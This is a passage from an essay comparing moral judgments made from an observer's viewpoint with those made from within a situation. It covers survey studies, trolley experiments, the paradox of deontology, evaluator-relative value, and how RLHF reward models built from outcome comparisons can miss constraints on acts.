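| Whose treatment | Before: kronor a year | Before: million kronor per treatment | After: kronor a year | After: million kronor per treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 1,542 | 40.6 | 9,432 | 0.2 |
| Other people's | 730 | 3.6 | 1,094 | 4.4 |
| Both | 1,247 | 21.7 | 4,205 | 16.8 |

Before the need was known, people offered about twice as much a year for their own treatment as for other people's, yet the implied value per treatment was 11 times as high. This is because the researchers divided each yearly payment by the yearly risk of infection. Respondents put their own risk at an average of 3.8 in 100,000, about a fifth of the actual average of 20 in 100,000:

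$$\frac{1{,}542}{0.000038}\approx 40.6\text{ million}\qquad\frac{730}{0.0002}\approx 3.6\text{ million}$$

Dividing payments by risk makes sense if people adjust what they offer to the size of the risk. But across the whole survey, people who thought they had a higher risk didn't offer noticeably more. So most of the elevenfold difference may come from dividing similar payments by very different risks, rather than from people valuing their own treatment so much more.

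The figure for people's own treatment after infection is so low for another reason. Respondents imagined paying the whole cost themselves, either at once or over 20 years, so the value was 20 times 9,432 kronor, or about 189,000. When they paid for others, they imagined all 8 million Swedish adults contributing 1,094 kronor each towards about 2,000 treatments a year, or 4.4 million per treatment. Olofsson and colleagues recognise that the method of payment explains the reversal. The values were much closer when payment was collective both before and after infection.

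The amounts people offered to pay for others are also hard to interpret as what they thought the treatment was worth. The amounts didn't rise reliably with respondents' income or the treatment's effectiveness. Olofsson and colleagues suggest that people may instead have named a suitable donation or a fair share of the cost.

Tsuchiya and Watson would not call these offers social preferences, because the respondents are still spending their own money. They reserve that term for judgments made on society's behalf, for example by respondents answering as an official with authority to decide for the population. Adding such distinctions gives five kinds of preference and five contexts. Two of the 25 combinations are impossible, which leaves 23 perspectives instead of six.

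Tsuchiya and Watson also show that asking people to judge "before the need is known" is ambiguous. If 1,000 people face a 5 per cent rate of illness, a respondent could picture any of these situations:

| What the respondent pictures | How many fall ill | What the answer can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 people will fall ill, and everyone knows who | 50 | Views about a certain outcome for known people |
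| Exactly 50 people will fall ill, but nobody knows who | 50 | Dislike of inequality |
| Each person has a separate 5 per cent chance | Around 50 | Dislike of inequality and risk, mixed together |
| There is a 5 per cent chance that everyone falls ill | 0 or 1,000 | Dislike of risk to society |

The expected number of patients is 50 in every row, so a survey that states only the rate can't show what its respondents object to. This matters when researchers compare judgments made before and after the need is known. Healthcare Economist's *Inequality aversion and option value* (2025) quotes a study in which people supported equality more when they judged beforehand. The researchers had predicted this if people worried more about risk to themselves than about inequality between others. Support for equality can therefore be partly a wish for insurance. That motive may have been too weak to matter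 when German students divided 18 euros.

### Health for oneself and health for others

Economists usually measure how bad an illness is by asking people about their own lives. In a time trade-off, someone imagines living ten years with a condition and says how many of those years they would give up to be healthy. A person who would give up one year values a year with the condition at 0.9 of a healthy year.

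In a person trade-off, the respondent says how many people cured of one condition would be as good as 100 people cured of another. In the version Tsuchiya and Watson describe, the respondent belongs to neither group.

Suppose people value life with migraine at 0.9 and life with severe breathlessness at 0.6, where full health is 1. Curing breathlessness brings a gain of 0.4, four times the gain from curing migraine, so 400 migraine cures should be as good as 100 cures for breathlessness. If respondents say it would take 1,000 migraine cures, they are giving the breathless patients more weight than people's choices about their own lives imply, perhaps because they think the worst-off should come first. But respondents trade years of life in one method and patients in the other, so the task changes along with the perspective, and a difference between the results doesn't by itself show that perspective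 matters.

Dolan and Green, in *Using the person trade-off approach to examine differences*, found that people's preferences about their own treatment differ from their preferences about treating others. Participants' comments suggested that the amount of health gained was important when they thought about others, whereas several earlier studies had found that the severity of the illness mattered at least as much. These principles can favour different patients. If treatment would raise one patient's health score from 0.2 to 0.4 and another's from 0.5 to 0.9, the first is more severely ill but the second gains twice as much.

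*Using Discrete Choice Experiments (DCEs) to Compare Social and Personal Preferences* (Wickramasekera, Ta and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent study and the cleanest comparison of the two kinds of preference. The researchers randomly assigned about 4,000 British adults to one of two nearly identical surveys. In both, respondents chose between pairs of life situations that differed in health, loneliness, housing, neighbourhood safety, employment and money. Respondents to the personal survey chose a life for themselves, while respondents to the social survey chose which life policymakers should try to bring about for a group of people in the UK.

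The researchers calculated how much household money people would trade for an improvement in each feature. The amounts for physical health, emotional problems, loneliness and safety didn't differ significantly between the surveys, but those for housing and employment did. People choosing for themselves preferred not working (for example, being retired) to looking after a sick or disabled relative, while people choosing for others preferred the reverse and ranked not working as the worst employment option.

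Wickramasekera and colleagues suggest that the social question made people think about who contributes to society, while the personal one may have made carers' lives less attractive by bringing to mind a relative who needed care. Another possibility is that people advising policymakers counted the benefit to the patient, who appears in neither description. If so, the two questions differed in whose interests respondents counted as well as in perspective.

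One weakness is that 26 per cent of people dropped out of the social survey, compared with 20 per cent for the personal one. The paper reports that these rates don't differ significantly, but with more than 6,000 people starting the surveys, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The uneven dropout may have made the randomly assigned groups less comparable. Still, the close agreement on health suggests that some of the much larger differences in other studies come from how people pay or answer. This agreement may not extend to life-saving treatment, because neither survey covered length of life or the chance of survival.

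### Choosing between completed lives

A survey can also ask people to judge an entire life. In March and April 2025, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues showed Americans pairs of life stories and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" (*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, 2026). After excluding people who rushed or failed checks for AI use, they had about 31,000 choices from 3,050 people. They weighted the analysis sample to resemble the US adult population.

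Each story covers a fictional person's work, family, pastimes and death in a few paragraphs. The researchers wrote 28 basic stories and randomly varied details such as income, hardship at work and age at death (60 to 90). This let them estimate how much income people would give up for a longer life without asking about small risks of death, which people find hard to judge.

They then gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model when they wrote the paper, and told it to answer as an adult American. It chose either immediately or after reasoning. The survey results were still unpublished, so the model couldn't have learned them in training. The percentages below follow from the correlations in the paper.

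| Who chose | Same choice as a random respondent | Same choice when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 61% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4, immediate answer | 66% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4, after reasoning | 68% | 94% |

GPT-5.4 therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Part of its advantage is that it was more consistent than people, who changed their minds about a quarter of the time when they saw the same pair four weeks later. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 picked the life most people truly preferred in 86 per cent of pairs when it answered immediately and 92 per cent when it reasoned first. They also estimate that an average of 20 per cent of people truly preferred the less popular life, so a model that always sided with the majority would be wrong about them. Telling GPT-5.4 about a respondent's age, family and attitudes didn't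 noticeably improve its predictions.

Reasoning before answering made GPT-5.4 better at predicting which life people would choose but worse at estimating how much income they would give up for more years. When it answered immediately, its choices implied that a longer life was worth about 45 per cent more income than people's choices did, a difference that could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, the figure was about 127 per cent, which chance can't easily explain. But the order of the stories affected the model's immediate answers about five times as strongly as it affected people's answers, and in the opposite direction.

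The question combines the two framings. Respondents see each life from outside, including its ending, but choose one for themselves. This gives them an imagined stake, but they make no decisions within the life. The researchers didn't compare their answers with those of people asked to imagine themselves at some point in the life.

In a sample story, a woman called Mia leaves school to tour with her brothers' folk band, never marries, and dies of meningitis four days after the diagnosis. The reader knows all this, as well as her income and age at death, and has to accept or reject the whole life. At 18, Mia would choose between the band and her other options with only a rough idea of where each might lead, and she could change course later.

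Even with the same information, someone living a life may choose differently from someone judging it. Abdel Haq and colleagues point out that people may say relationships matter more than income and still take the better-paid job, or believe that life is priceless and forget to fasten a seatbelt. Comparing completed lives removes temptation and inattention, which helps researchers find out what people value but makes the answers a poor guide to what people will do from day to day.

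People's tastes also adapt to the lives they lead. According to Healthcare Economist's account of work by Dolan and colleagues, patients in health surveys often rate life with an illness higher than people who only imagine having it, though patients who have adapted to a disease might value its treatment less. Mia may care more about playing music than about marriage or money, while a reader who doesn't play an instrument may see mainly a low income and a lonely old age. Asking which life the reader would prefer "for yourself" leaves unclear whether they should imagine living Mia's life with her tastes or their own.

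## Whether both judgments can be right

Departing from what an observer would prefer doesn't by itself show that someone has made a mistake. We might naturally call a stakeholder biased for keeping more of 20 dollars than a neutral spectator would have given them. We would be less inclined to say this of someone who thinks it would be for the best if the wind blew a man off the footbridge but refuses to push him, although this person also departs from what an observer would prefer.

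People who judge differently under the two framings are plainly not mistaken when the two questions are about different things (what is better and what is permissible) or describe different facts. But someone who thinks a 12–8 split is fair only when they get the 12, and would be embarrassed to give that as their reason, is plainly mistaken by their own standards. Cases where people stand by their reason are harder. A person who won't push the man may say, "Because I would be the one killing him," and philosophers disagree about whether that is a good reason.

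### The case for judging from outside

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith imagined a European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. The man says some sad things and sleeps soundly, though he would lie awake all night if he expected to lose his little finger in the morning. Yet he would be horrified to let the people of China die to save the finger. Smith argued that we correct our feelings by imagining how an impartial spectator would see us, as one person among many.

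However, Smith's spectator judges conduct as well as ranking outcomes. The spectator condemns a poor man who steals from a rich one, even if the poor man gains more than the rich man loses.

Henry Sidgwick came closer to a pure outside view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). From what he called the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than anyone else's, and he concluded that a rational person should aim at the good of all. But he also thought it rational for people to give special weight to their own lives, and he never reconciled the two views to his own satisfaction.

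In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi turned impartiality into a calculation. Like participants in the veil-of-ignorance experiments, his impartial observer has an equal chance of being anyone, but also takes on that person's tastes. (A reader judging Mia's life would therefore imagine caring about music as much as she does.) Harsanyi argued that an observer who follows the standard rules for choosing under risk will rank worlds of *n* people by their average utility:

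$$W=\frac{u_1+u_2+\dots+u_n}{n}$$

The footbridge case involves five workers, the large man and the person who could push him. If each death reduces total utility by 100 units and the guilt of pushing reduces it by 60, the average loss across the seven people is 160/7, or about 23, with pushing and 500/7, or about 71, without it. The observer therefore prefers pushing, even after allowing for the possibility of being the one who has to do it. But this calculation includes the killing only as a death and a bad experience for the killer, whereas people who say it is wrong to push usually mean more than that it would be unpleasant.

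Joshua Greene argues for the outside view in another way, by trying to show that some intuitions about acts are unreliable. *Solving the Trolley Problem* (Greene, 2016) describes experiments in which people read about a man named Joe, who can stop the trolley with another man's body. Each person read one version of the story and rated the act on a nine-point scale, with higher numbers meaning more acceptable.

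| How Joe makes the man fall | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Pushes him by hand | 3.89 |
| Pushes him with a pole | 4.15 |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch beside him | 5.14 |
| Opens a trapdoor with a distant switch | 5.02 |

People's judgments depended on whether Joe moved the man with the force of his own muscles, which Greene and his colleagues call personal force. Touching the man or standing near him made no reliable difference. Greene doubts that anyone considers personal force morally important. If a friend phoned from the tracks for advice, you would be unlikely to reply that the answer depends on whether they would have to push the man or could use a switch. This is a debunking argument, which explains where a judgment comes from in a way that gives people less reason to trust it.

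The argument is sound but limited, because the effect is only about one point, and removing personal force brings the average to the middle of the scale rather than to clear approval. In a further experiment, Joe has to cross a narrow footbridge to reach a switch, and another man is in the way. People gave Joe an average of 6.25 if he ran across and knocked the man off as a side effect, but 4.98 if he deliberately pushed him aside. Both acts involve personal force, so people were responding partly to what Joe intended, which many philosophers do think matters. Greene suspects that this response may also reflect limits in how our minds represent actions, but that claim is more controversial.

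Participants in these experiments were also judging Joe, not imagining themselves on the bridge. If the argument succeeds, it counts against some judgments about acts, including those that observers make. Judgments about outcomes have similar problems. Switching from choosing to matching reversed the ranking of the road-safety programmes, and few would say that the way a question is answered should affect how much a life is worth. Anyone who distrusts every type of judgment that responds to an irrelevant feature will also have to distrust many outside-view judgments.

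### The case for judging from within

The philosopher Bernard Williams published two influential examples in 1973. In one, George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he declines, a keener chemist will take it and make faster progress. A comparison of outcomes favours George taking the job. Williams objected that deciding this way requires George to treat his deepest convictions as just another preference, and to act against them whenever other people's plans change which choice has the better outcome. He thought this destroyed George's integrity, meaning the connection between his actions and the convictions that shape his life.

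In Williams's other example, an army captain is about to have 20 captives shot, but offers a visitor named Jim the chance to shoot one and save the rest. Williams thought that Jim should probably accept. He objected to the view that only outcomes matter because it makes the answer obvious and makes Jim as responsible for the 20 people the captain would kill as for the one he would kill himself. Describing the outcomes only as "one dies" or "20 die" leaves out the captain's decision, and therefore who is responsible for what.

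Thomas Nagel developed the idea of agent-relative reasons in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Everyone has an agent-neutral reason to want less pain in the world, whoever feels it, while a reason not to torture anyone oneself is agent-relative. In Nagel's example, your friends are badly hurt on a remote road, and the only person with a car has locked herself in her bathroom. You could make her hand over the keys by twisting her grandchild's arm. From outside, a child's sore arm is much less bad than your friends going without treatment. But you would have to aim at the child's pain and twist harder if it wasn't hurting enough. Nagel thinks a person acting from inside the situation has a reason not to aim at something bad in this way, even to get a better result.

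Nagel gives a real case in the London Review of Books essay *Types of Intuition* (2021). During the Second World War, British intelligence sent the philosopher Stuart Hampshire to question a collaborator whom the French Resistance had captured and intended to shoot. The prisoner would talk only if Hampshire promised to hand him over to the British. Hampshire couldn't honestly promise this and wouldn't lie, so he learned nothing, and the French shot the man. The likely outcomes favoured lying, since the prisoner would die anyway and his information might have helped the Allies.

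Nagel interprets refusals like Hampshire's as respect for a status that everyone has. On this view, each person has a boundary that others may not cross, even to prevent more crossings of the same kind. If people could cross it whenever doing so produced a better total outcome, nobody would have that protection. Because the protection is the same for everyone, this is a reply to the charge that the view from within is just partiality. The argument doesn't show that people really have this status. Nagel offers it only as a way of valuing people that is as intelligible as adding up their happiness.

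### Anna, Ben and Carl

Even a detailed ranking of worlds can't include all this. It can count killing as worse than accidental death, but an example shows why that isn't enough.

Suppose Ben and Carl are each about to kill someone, and Anna can stop them both only by killing a third person. Intuitively, Anna should not kill, just as Ben and Carl should not. *Paradox of Deontology* (Hurley, 2013) describes cases with this structure for killing, lying and injuring. Philosophers call a rule a constraint if it applies even when breaking it would prevent more violations by others.

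Suppose that everyone should bring about the best world they can. In the footbridge case, this is easy to reconcile with a rule against killing. If an accidental death has a badness of 1 and a killing has a badness of *k*, pushing the man makes things worse whenever *k* is more than 5. But Anna must choose between one killing and two, and *k* is less than 2*k* however large *k* is. A ranking that is the same for everyone and counts more killings as worse therefore implies that Anna should kill, so it can express the goal of minimising killing but not a rule against killing.

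Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, considers the obvious fix, which is to count Anna's killings as worse than Ben's and Carl's put together. That would give the right answer for Anna. But if Ben could kill one person to stop Anna and Carl, the ranking would imply that he should, even though the constraint applies to him as much as to Anna.

No shared ranking of this kind can satisfy both constraints. Write A for the world in which only Anna kills, BC for the one in which Ben and Carl do, and so on, with ≻ meaning "is better than". The constraint on Anna requires BC ≻ A, and the constraint on Ben requires AC ≻ B. Because extra killings make a world worse, A ≻ AC and B ≻ BC. Putting these together gives

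$$BC \succ A \succ AC \succ B \succ BC$$

which would make BC better than itself. The proof assumes that the value of a world depends on who kills but not on why they do it, and one way out of the problem rejects that assumption.

For anyone who accepts the constraint, respondents who rank worlds by the number of killings may be correct about which world is better, and their ranking may still be the wrong guide to what Anna should do. Better wording or more careful respondents can't remove this problem from a survey that asks everyone to rank the same worlds.

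### A separate ranking for each person

In the early 1980s, the economist Amartya Sen suggested that the value of a state of affairs could depend on the evaluator's position. He asked why Desdemona's death should have the same moral value from the position of Othello, her husband and killer, as from that of someone uninvolved. An evaluator-relative ranking gives each person their own order:

| Whose ranking | Better | Worse |
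|---|---|---|
| Anna's | Ben and Carl kill | Anna kills |
| Ben's | Anna and Carl kill | Ben kills |
| Carl's | Anna and Ben kill | Carl kills |

If each person brings about the best world according to their own ranking, nobody kills to prevent the others from killing. The contradiction disappears because the three rankings no longer have to be combined into one. A bystander can have a fourth ranking, in which one killing is better than two. The bystander could then hope that Anna kills, and Anna could refuse, without either being mistaken.

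Sen argues that values can vary with position and still be objective, as long as they don't vary with who is judging. On this view, there is a right answer about how the worlds rank from Anna's position, and a bystander can work it out as well as she can. Thomas (1997), in *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, also uses evaluator relativity to explain away an apparent inconsistency between moral judgments, but argues that Sen's version conflates two different ideas.

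The main objection is that separate rankings leave "better outcome" without a clear meaning. "Better relative to Anna" can't mean "better for Anna", because constraints sometimes require people to sacrifice their own interests. Schroeder argues that if the phrase is only a technical term for whatever ordering gives the right answers, we might as well say that Anna should bring about what is most "orange relative to Anna". That version of the theory would make the same recommendations, but nobody would find it attractive. The original theory is appealing because of the thought that it can't be wrong to make things go best, in the ordinary sense of "best".

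Schroeder (2006), in *Not So Promising After All*, shows that the thought fails even if the ordinary word "good" is evaluator-relative. Suppose Anna says, "Anyone may always bring about the best outcome." By "best" she means best by her own ranking, in which her own killings count most heavily against an outcome. If Ben could kill to stop Anna and Carl from killing, the best outcome by Anna's ranking is that Ben kills. But Anna also believes that Ben must not kill, so she has to reject her own general statement. Ben and Carl face the same problem when they talk about other people. Muñoz makes the related complaint that consequentialism is compelling because it judges acts by their outcomes, and that building the difference between killing and letting die into the ranking gives this up.

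These objections seem right about what the rankings can explain. The rankings can still record what each person should do, but their order then comes from the constraint, so it can't be the reason for the constraint.

In *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, Howard tries to keep a single ranking by changing what it ranks. In one example, you are well off and queuing to collect a prize of free groceries. Only one prize is left, and you decide the woman in the next queue should have it because she probably needs it more. Then you realise you are looking in a mirror. "She gets the prize" and "I get the prize" describe the same event, but you valued them differently before you recognised yourself.

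Howard similarly distinguishes "I kill" from "Anna kills". Only Anna can face the first as an outcome of her own choice. Everyone can therefore rank "I kill" below "two other people kill" without implying that Ben should do anything to stop Anna. Howard claims to have shown only that this ranking is consistent, not that it is justified. If he is right, an outside-view question cannot include the outcome that matters most to Anna, because an observer can rank "Anna kills" but not Anna's "I kill".

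### What a bystander should hope for

So far, accepting the constraint has meant that what Anna should do and what the bystander should want permanently differ. Kieran Setiya's "Must Consequentialists Kill?" (2018) offers a view that would remove this difference, on which a bystander generally shouldn't want Anna to kill if she shouldn't.

Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, had already reached a similar position by asking what the bystander should do if she could stop Anna. Someone who believes in the constraint can say that the bystander should stop Anna, even though more people will die. Everyone would then share the aim that nobody kills to prevent more killings. Dougherty thinks this answers the charge that constraints are about keeping one's own hands clean, because the bystander opposes the killing even though her hands are clean whatever Anna does.

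This view avoids the contradiction by making a killing's purpose matter. The world in which Anna kills to stop Ben and Carl differs from one in which she kills without that purpose, so it can rank below the world in which Ben and Carl kill. It can then be wrong for Anna to kill even under a ranking that is the same for everyone, provided the ranking doesn't just count killings. Dougherty doesn't think such a ranking is correct, but he doesn't find it absurd.

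*Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017) quotes the two theses Setiya uses to define consequentialism. The first is that you should perform an act whose consequences you should prefer to those of the alternatives. The second is that which consequences you should prefer doesn't depend on who you are. Someone who thinks everybody should prefer that Anna refrain can accept both theses.

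The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objects, in *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology*, that a killing would have to be worse the more killings it prevents. With Anna's numbers, killing one person to prevent two ordinary killings must be worse than two ordinary killings. Now suppose that Ben and Carl are each about to kill one person to prevent two ordinary killings, and Anna can stop them both by killing someone. Her act must be worse than both of theirs together, and so worse than four ordinary killings. Killing someone to prevent two acts like Anna's must then be worse than eight. Yet killing someone to help others doesn't seem worse than killing them for selfish reasons.

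Setiya, whom Chappell quotes, replies by taking events in order. If the only way to save people is to kill an innocent stranger, the situation is already as bad as one in which they die, and "the damage has been done". The killing makes it worse. Chappell answers that the damage hasn't really been done, since it would be a great improvement if the people escaped without anyone else being harmed. An anonymous commenter below the post offers what may be a better defence, arguing that it seems strange for the situation to keep getting worse only because we assume that an outcome's value is built up from the values of its parts. If the question is simply what people should prefer, there are no such values to add up.

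One could instead stop the escalation by counting all killings-to-prevent-killings as equally bad and trying to minimise them. Portmore's *Consequentializing Constraints* discusses a similar view about promises, on which people should give priority to minimising promise-breaking that aims to prevent other promise-breaking. But applied to killing, this view brings back the original problem, because when Ben and Carl are both about to kill to prevent killings, Anna can reduce the number of such killings from two to one by committing one herself.

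Cox and Hammerton (2021), in *Setiya on Consequentialism and Constraints*, argue that Setiya's account misses some features of constraints, but they find it highly plausible that what an agent is required to do and what others should morally prefer her to do are linked in the cases at issue. They think that in at least one case an agent-neutral reason derives from an agent-relative one. If that is generally true, the fact that Anna ought to refrain is why the bystander should hope she does. The two framings would agree, but the bystander would have to answer the embedded question before ranking the worlds, so her ranking wouldn't be independent evidence about what Anna should do.

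Sen and Setiya therefore disagree about what it means when an observer who knows everything, including why Anna would kill, still ranks the worlds differently than she does. On Sen's approach they can both be right, whereas on Setiya's at least one of them must be wrong. I think both views have serious problems, but Setiya's has the advantage of matching how people ordinarily talk about wrongdoing, since it would be odd to tell Anna that she mustn't kill while hoping that she ignores the advice.

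### Adjusting each judgment in the light of the other

John Rawls gave the name "reflective equilibrium" to the method most philosophers use for conflicts like this. A person starts with judgments about particular cases and with general principles, looks for conflicts between them, and revises whichever they have less reason to believe until everything fits. No judgment is safe from revision. In Anna's case, the conflict is between three claims:

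- A world with fewer killings is better.
- Anna should not kill.
- It is never wrong to bring about the better world.

Most consequentialists give up the second claim, and Nagel gives up the third. Setiya gives up the first in cases where someone kills to prevent other killings. Sen's approach keeps versions of all three, but "better" no longer means the same thing throughout.

Other cases can help someone decide. If Anna could prevent a million killings instead of two, many people who accept the constraint would think she should kill. They might then revise the second claim to say that she must not kill unless enough lives are at stake, so a judgment about outcomes would limit a judgment about acts. Conversely, someone who accepts the third claim in the abstract may consider a case of torturing a prisoner for information, find they can't believe it is permissible, and decide that the claim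 was too simple.

Greene wants to add psychology to reflective equilibrium, and he calls the result "double-wide" reflective equilibrium. Someone who learns that personal force affects their judgments, and thinks it shouldn't, has a reason to judge pushing a man with a pole the same way as dropping him through a trapdoor. But this doesn't settle which judgment to change. They could become more willing to accept the pushing or less willing to accept the trapdoor.

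An explanation of a judgment can also justify it while changing its role. David Hume argued that rules about property and promises serve everyone's interests only if people follow them even when breaking them would do more good. People who have absorbed such rules feel that stealing is simply wrong, without thinking about the rules' purpose. Nagel finds this convincing for property and concludes that societies may redesign property rights for the common good. He doesn't think this account fully explains rights such as the right not to be tortured.

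Nagel also explains why the method may not produce agreement. Scientists can test theories against observations because what they observe causes the observations, but nobody has found a comparable link between moral facts and moral intuitions. Deciding whether an evolutionary explanation discredits an intuition therefore takes further moral judgment. For example, a consequentialist sees the speed and emotion of people's reaction against torture as signs of a crude instinct, while an opponent would expect the same reaction from anyone who recognises how terrible torture is.

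Two people who start with the same conflict could also reach different conclusions if one gives up principles more readily than judgments about cases, like the participants in Schönegger and Grodeck's experiment, and the other has the opposite tendency. Nagel thinks there are two stable positions, one that keeps constraints as a basic part of morality and one that doesn't. He prefers the first because he believes people would lose something valuable if they stopped seeing each other as inviolable, and he accepts that his opponents will say this assumes what he is trying to prove.

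## AI systems trained on human comparisons of outcomes

A person can believe both that it would be better if fewer people died and that it would be wrong to kill someone to achieve that. A reward model gives each item a single score, so it can't represent the two beliefs separately. Which belief the score reflects depends on what the developers showed people and what they asked them.

### From comparisons to scores

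Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with people picking which of two items they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, then adjust an AI system so that its behaviour scores highly on that model.

The fitting assumes that people choose the higher-scoring item more reliably when the gap between the scores is larger. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of items A and B, the probability that someone prefers A is

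$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(B)-r(A)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent. Rearranging the formula gives the gap that matches any observed percentage:

$$r(A)-r(B)=\ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1-P(A \succ B)}$$

If 90 per cent of people prefer A to B, A's score is higher than B's by ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2. With many items, a computer searches for the scores that make the recorded answers most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 102.2 and 100 fit as well as 2.2 and 0.

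The gap measures how reliably people choose one item over the other, not how much better that item is. If 90 per cent of people prefer one death to five, and 90 per cent prefer one headache to two, both gaps are 2.2.

### Choosing an act by the score of its outcome

Suppose 90 per cent of people prefer "one person dies" to "five people die", so the outcomes score 2.2 and 0. A system that chooses acts by these scores controls the trapdoor under the large man in the trolley problem. Five people will die unless it opens the trapdoor, which would kill only the man, so it opens it. But when Barak-Corren and colleagues described this case on its own, 59 per cent of people said they wouldn't drop the man.

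The reward model has learned people's answers correctly, but the items did not mention the act, which the second row of the table adds. The 90 per cent figure is invented, and the 41 per cent figure is based on the assumption that people comparing the two descriptions would split the same way they did when asked what they would do.

| Items compared | Prefer the first | Score gap | What the system does |
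|---|---|---|---|
| "One person dies" or "five people die" | 90% | 2.2 | Opens the trapdoor |
| "Someone drops a man to his death and five people live" or "nobody drops him and five people die" | 41% | −0.4 | Leaves it shut |

Mentioning the killing isn't always enough, because a score that counts everyone's killings alike can't express a constraint against killing, as in Anna's case. The score would have to treat the system's own killings differently. Reward functions can do this, because they often score the system's own actions. But developers would then need people's judgments about what an AI system may do, and people might judge Anna differently.

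The training examples also need to separate the act from the outcome. If the option with fewer deaths is always the one in which nobody kills, the choices fit a rule about deaths and a rule about killing equally well. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested how language models handle this kind of ambiguity. The models read examples in which a user always picked the option with both a certain value, such as avoiding harm, and a certain surface feature, such as formal language. They then predicted the user's choice when one option had the value and the other had the feature. On average, nine models followed the value only 30 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The models learned from examples in a prompt, so a reward model trained on many more comparisons might do better, but the ambiguity in the data would be the same.

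Rankings of outcomes can also fail to show whether a risk is worth taking. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a safe act is worth 0 and a risky one has an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who compares the outcomes without error will rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so a system can't learn from their answers whether to gamble.

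### Outcomes, trajectories and replies

The items people compare differ between applications. The Moral Machine showed final outcomes of car crashes. In robotics and simulated games, people often compare trajectories, which are records of what a system did over several steps. People who help train language models usually compare replies to the same prompt.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues list ChatGPT, Google DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2 among the systems whose developers used comparisons of single replies. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues say this is still the usual method and that, as far as they know, developers haven't widely adopted comparisons of whole conversations.

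Some training no longer uses human preferences. Developers can instead reward a model for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that this could make human feedback less important, but say it remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

Someone comparing replies is therefore not ranking worlds. If a user asks whether to stop taking a medicine, the rater sees two pieces of advice but not the user's health a month later. Like a survey respondent who judges whether John should flip the switch, the rater is an observer judging someone else's act. The trapdoor example illustrates the risk of using rankings of outcomes to choose acts, but it doesn't describe how developers usually train chatbots.

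### Judging by reward or by regret

A person comparing two trajectories can consider what happened or how well the system chose. The 2022 paper by Knox and colleagues turns these possibilities into two models. The standard model assumes that people compare partial return, the total reward a system collected during the trajectory. For trajectories σ₁ and σ₂,

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2)=\text{logistic}\left(\sum_{\sigma_1} r-\sum_{\sigma_2} r\right),\qquad \text{logistic}(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

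This is the earlier formula with totals in place of single scores. The alternative assumes that people compare regret, which is how far the system fell short of the best it could have done:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2)=\text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_2)-\text{regret}(\sigma_1)\big)$$

When chance plays no part,

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(\text{start})-\left(\sum_{\sigma} r+V^*(\text{end})\right)$$

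where *V*\* is the most reward the system could still collect from a given position.

Suppose a van is five steps from its destination and each step carries a penalty of 1. In one trajectory, it takes two steps towards the destination, and in the other, it takes two steps away.

| | Towards | Away |
|---|---|---|
| Reward collected | −2 | −2 |
| Best possible from the start | −5 | −5 |
| Best possible from the end | −3 | −7 |
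| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

The partial-return model predicts that people will split evenly, because both trajectories have a return of −2. The regret model predicts that 98 per cent will prefer the van that moved towards its destination.

When chance is involved, the full definition of regret compares each action with the one that is best on average, so luck doesn't affect it. For example, buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision even if it wins a large reward.

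Judging by partial return resembles an outside-view comparison of outcomes, while judging by regret considers the system's position and options, as an embedded question does. But regret isn't a deontic judgment, because it measures shortfalls in the same reward that partial return adds up. If the reward counts only deaths, leaving the trapdoor shut has a regret of four deaths, no matter how wrong people think it would be to open it.

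To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a delivery van earns 50 dollars for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and pays a dollar or two for most moves. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After excluding people who misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

Average loss measures each model's errors, so lower is better. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69. The partial return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50, 54 and 57 per cent for the answer a person actually gave. The regret model therefore predicted people's choices better than the partial return model, but neither predicted them well.

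Other results also support the regret model. With the difference in reward between two routes held constant, people still tended to prefer the route that left the van better placed. Rewards learned with the regret model produced good driving more often when there were fewer than about 100 answers to learn from. With about 180 or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving.

All participants knew what each event in the game was worth. The experiment therefore shows how people turn known values into comparisons, whereas with moral dilemmas, researchers usually want to discover the values themselves.

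### What happens if developers assume the wrong model

Knox and colleagues show in their 2023 paper that if people judge by regret but developers assume partial return, the scores the developers learn approximate each action's advantage rather than its reward. The advantage is 0 for the best available action and negative for worse ones. In the van example, a step towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. A van that uses these scores as rewards will still make its delivery, because no route can total more than 0.

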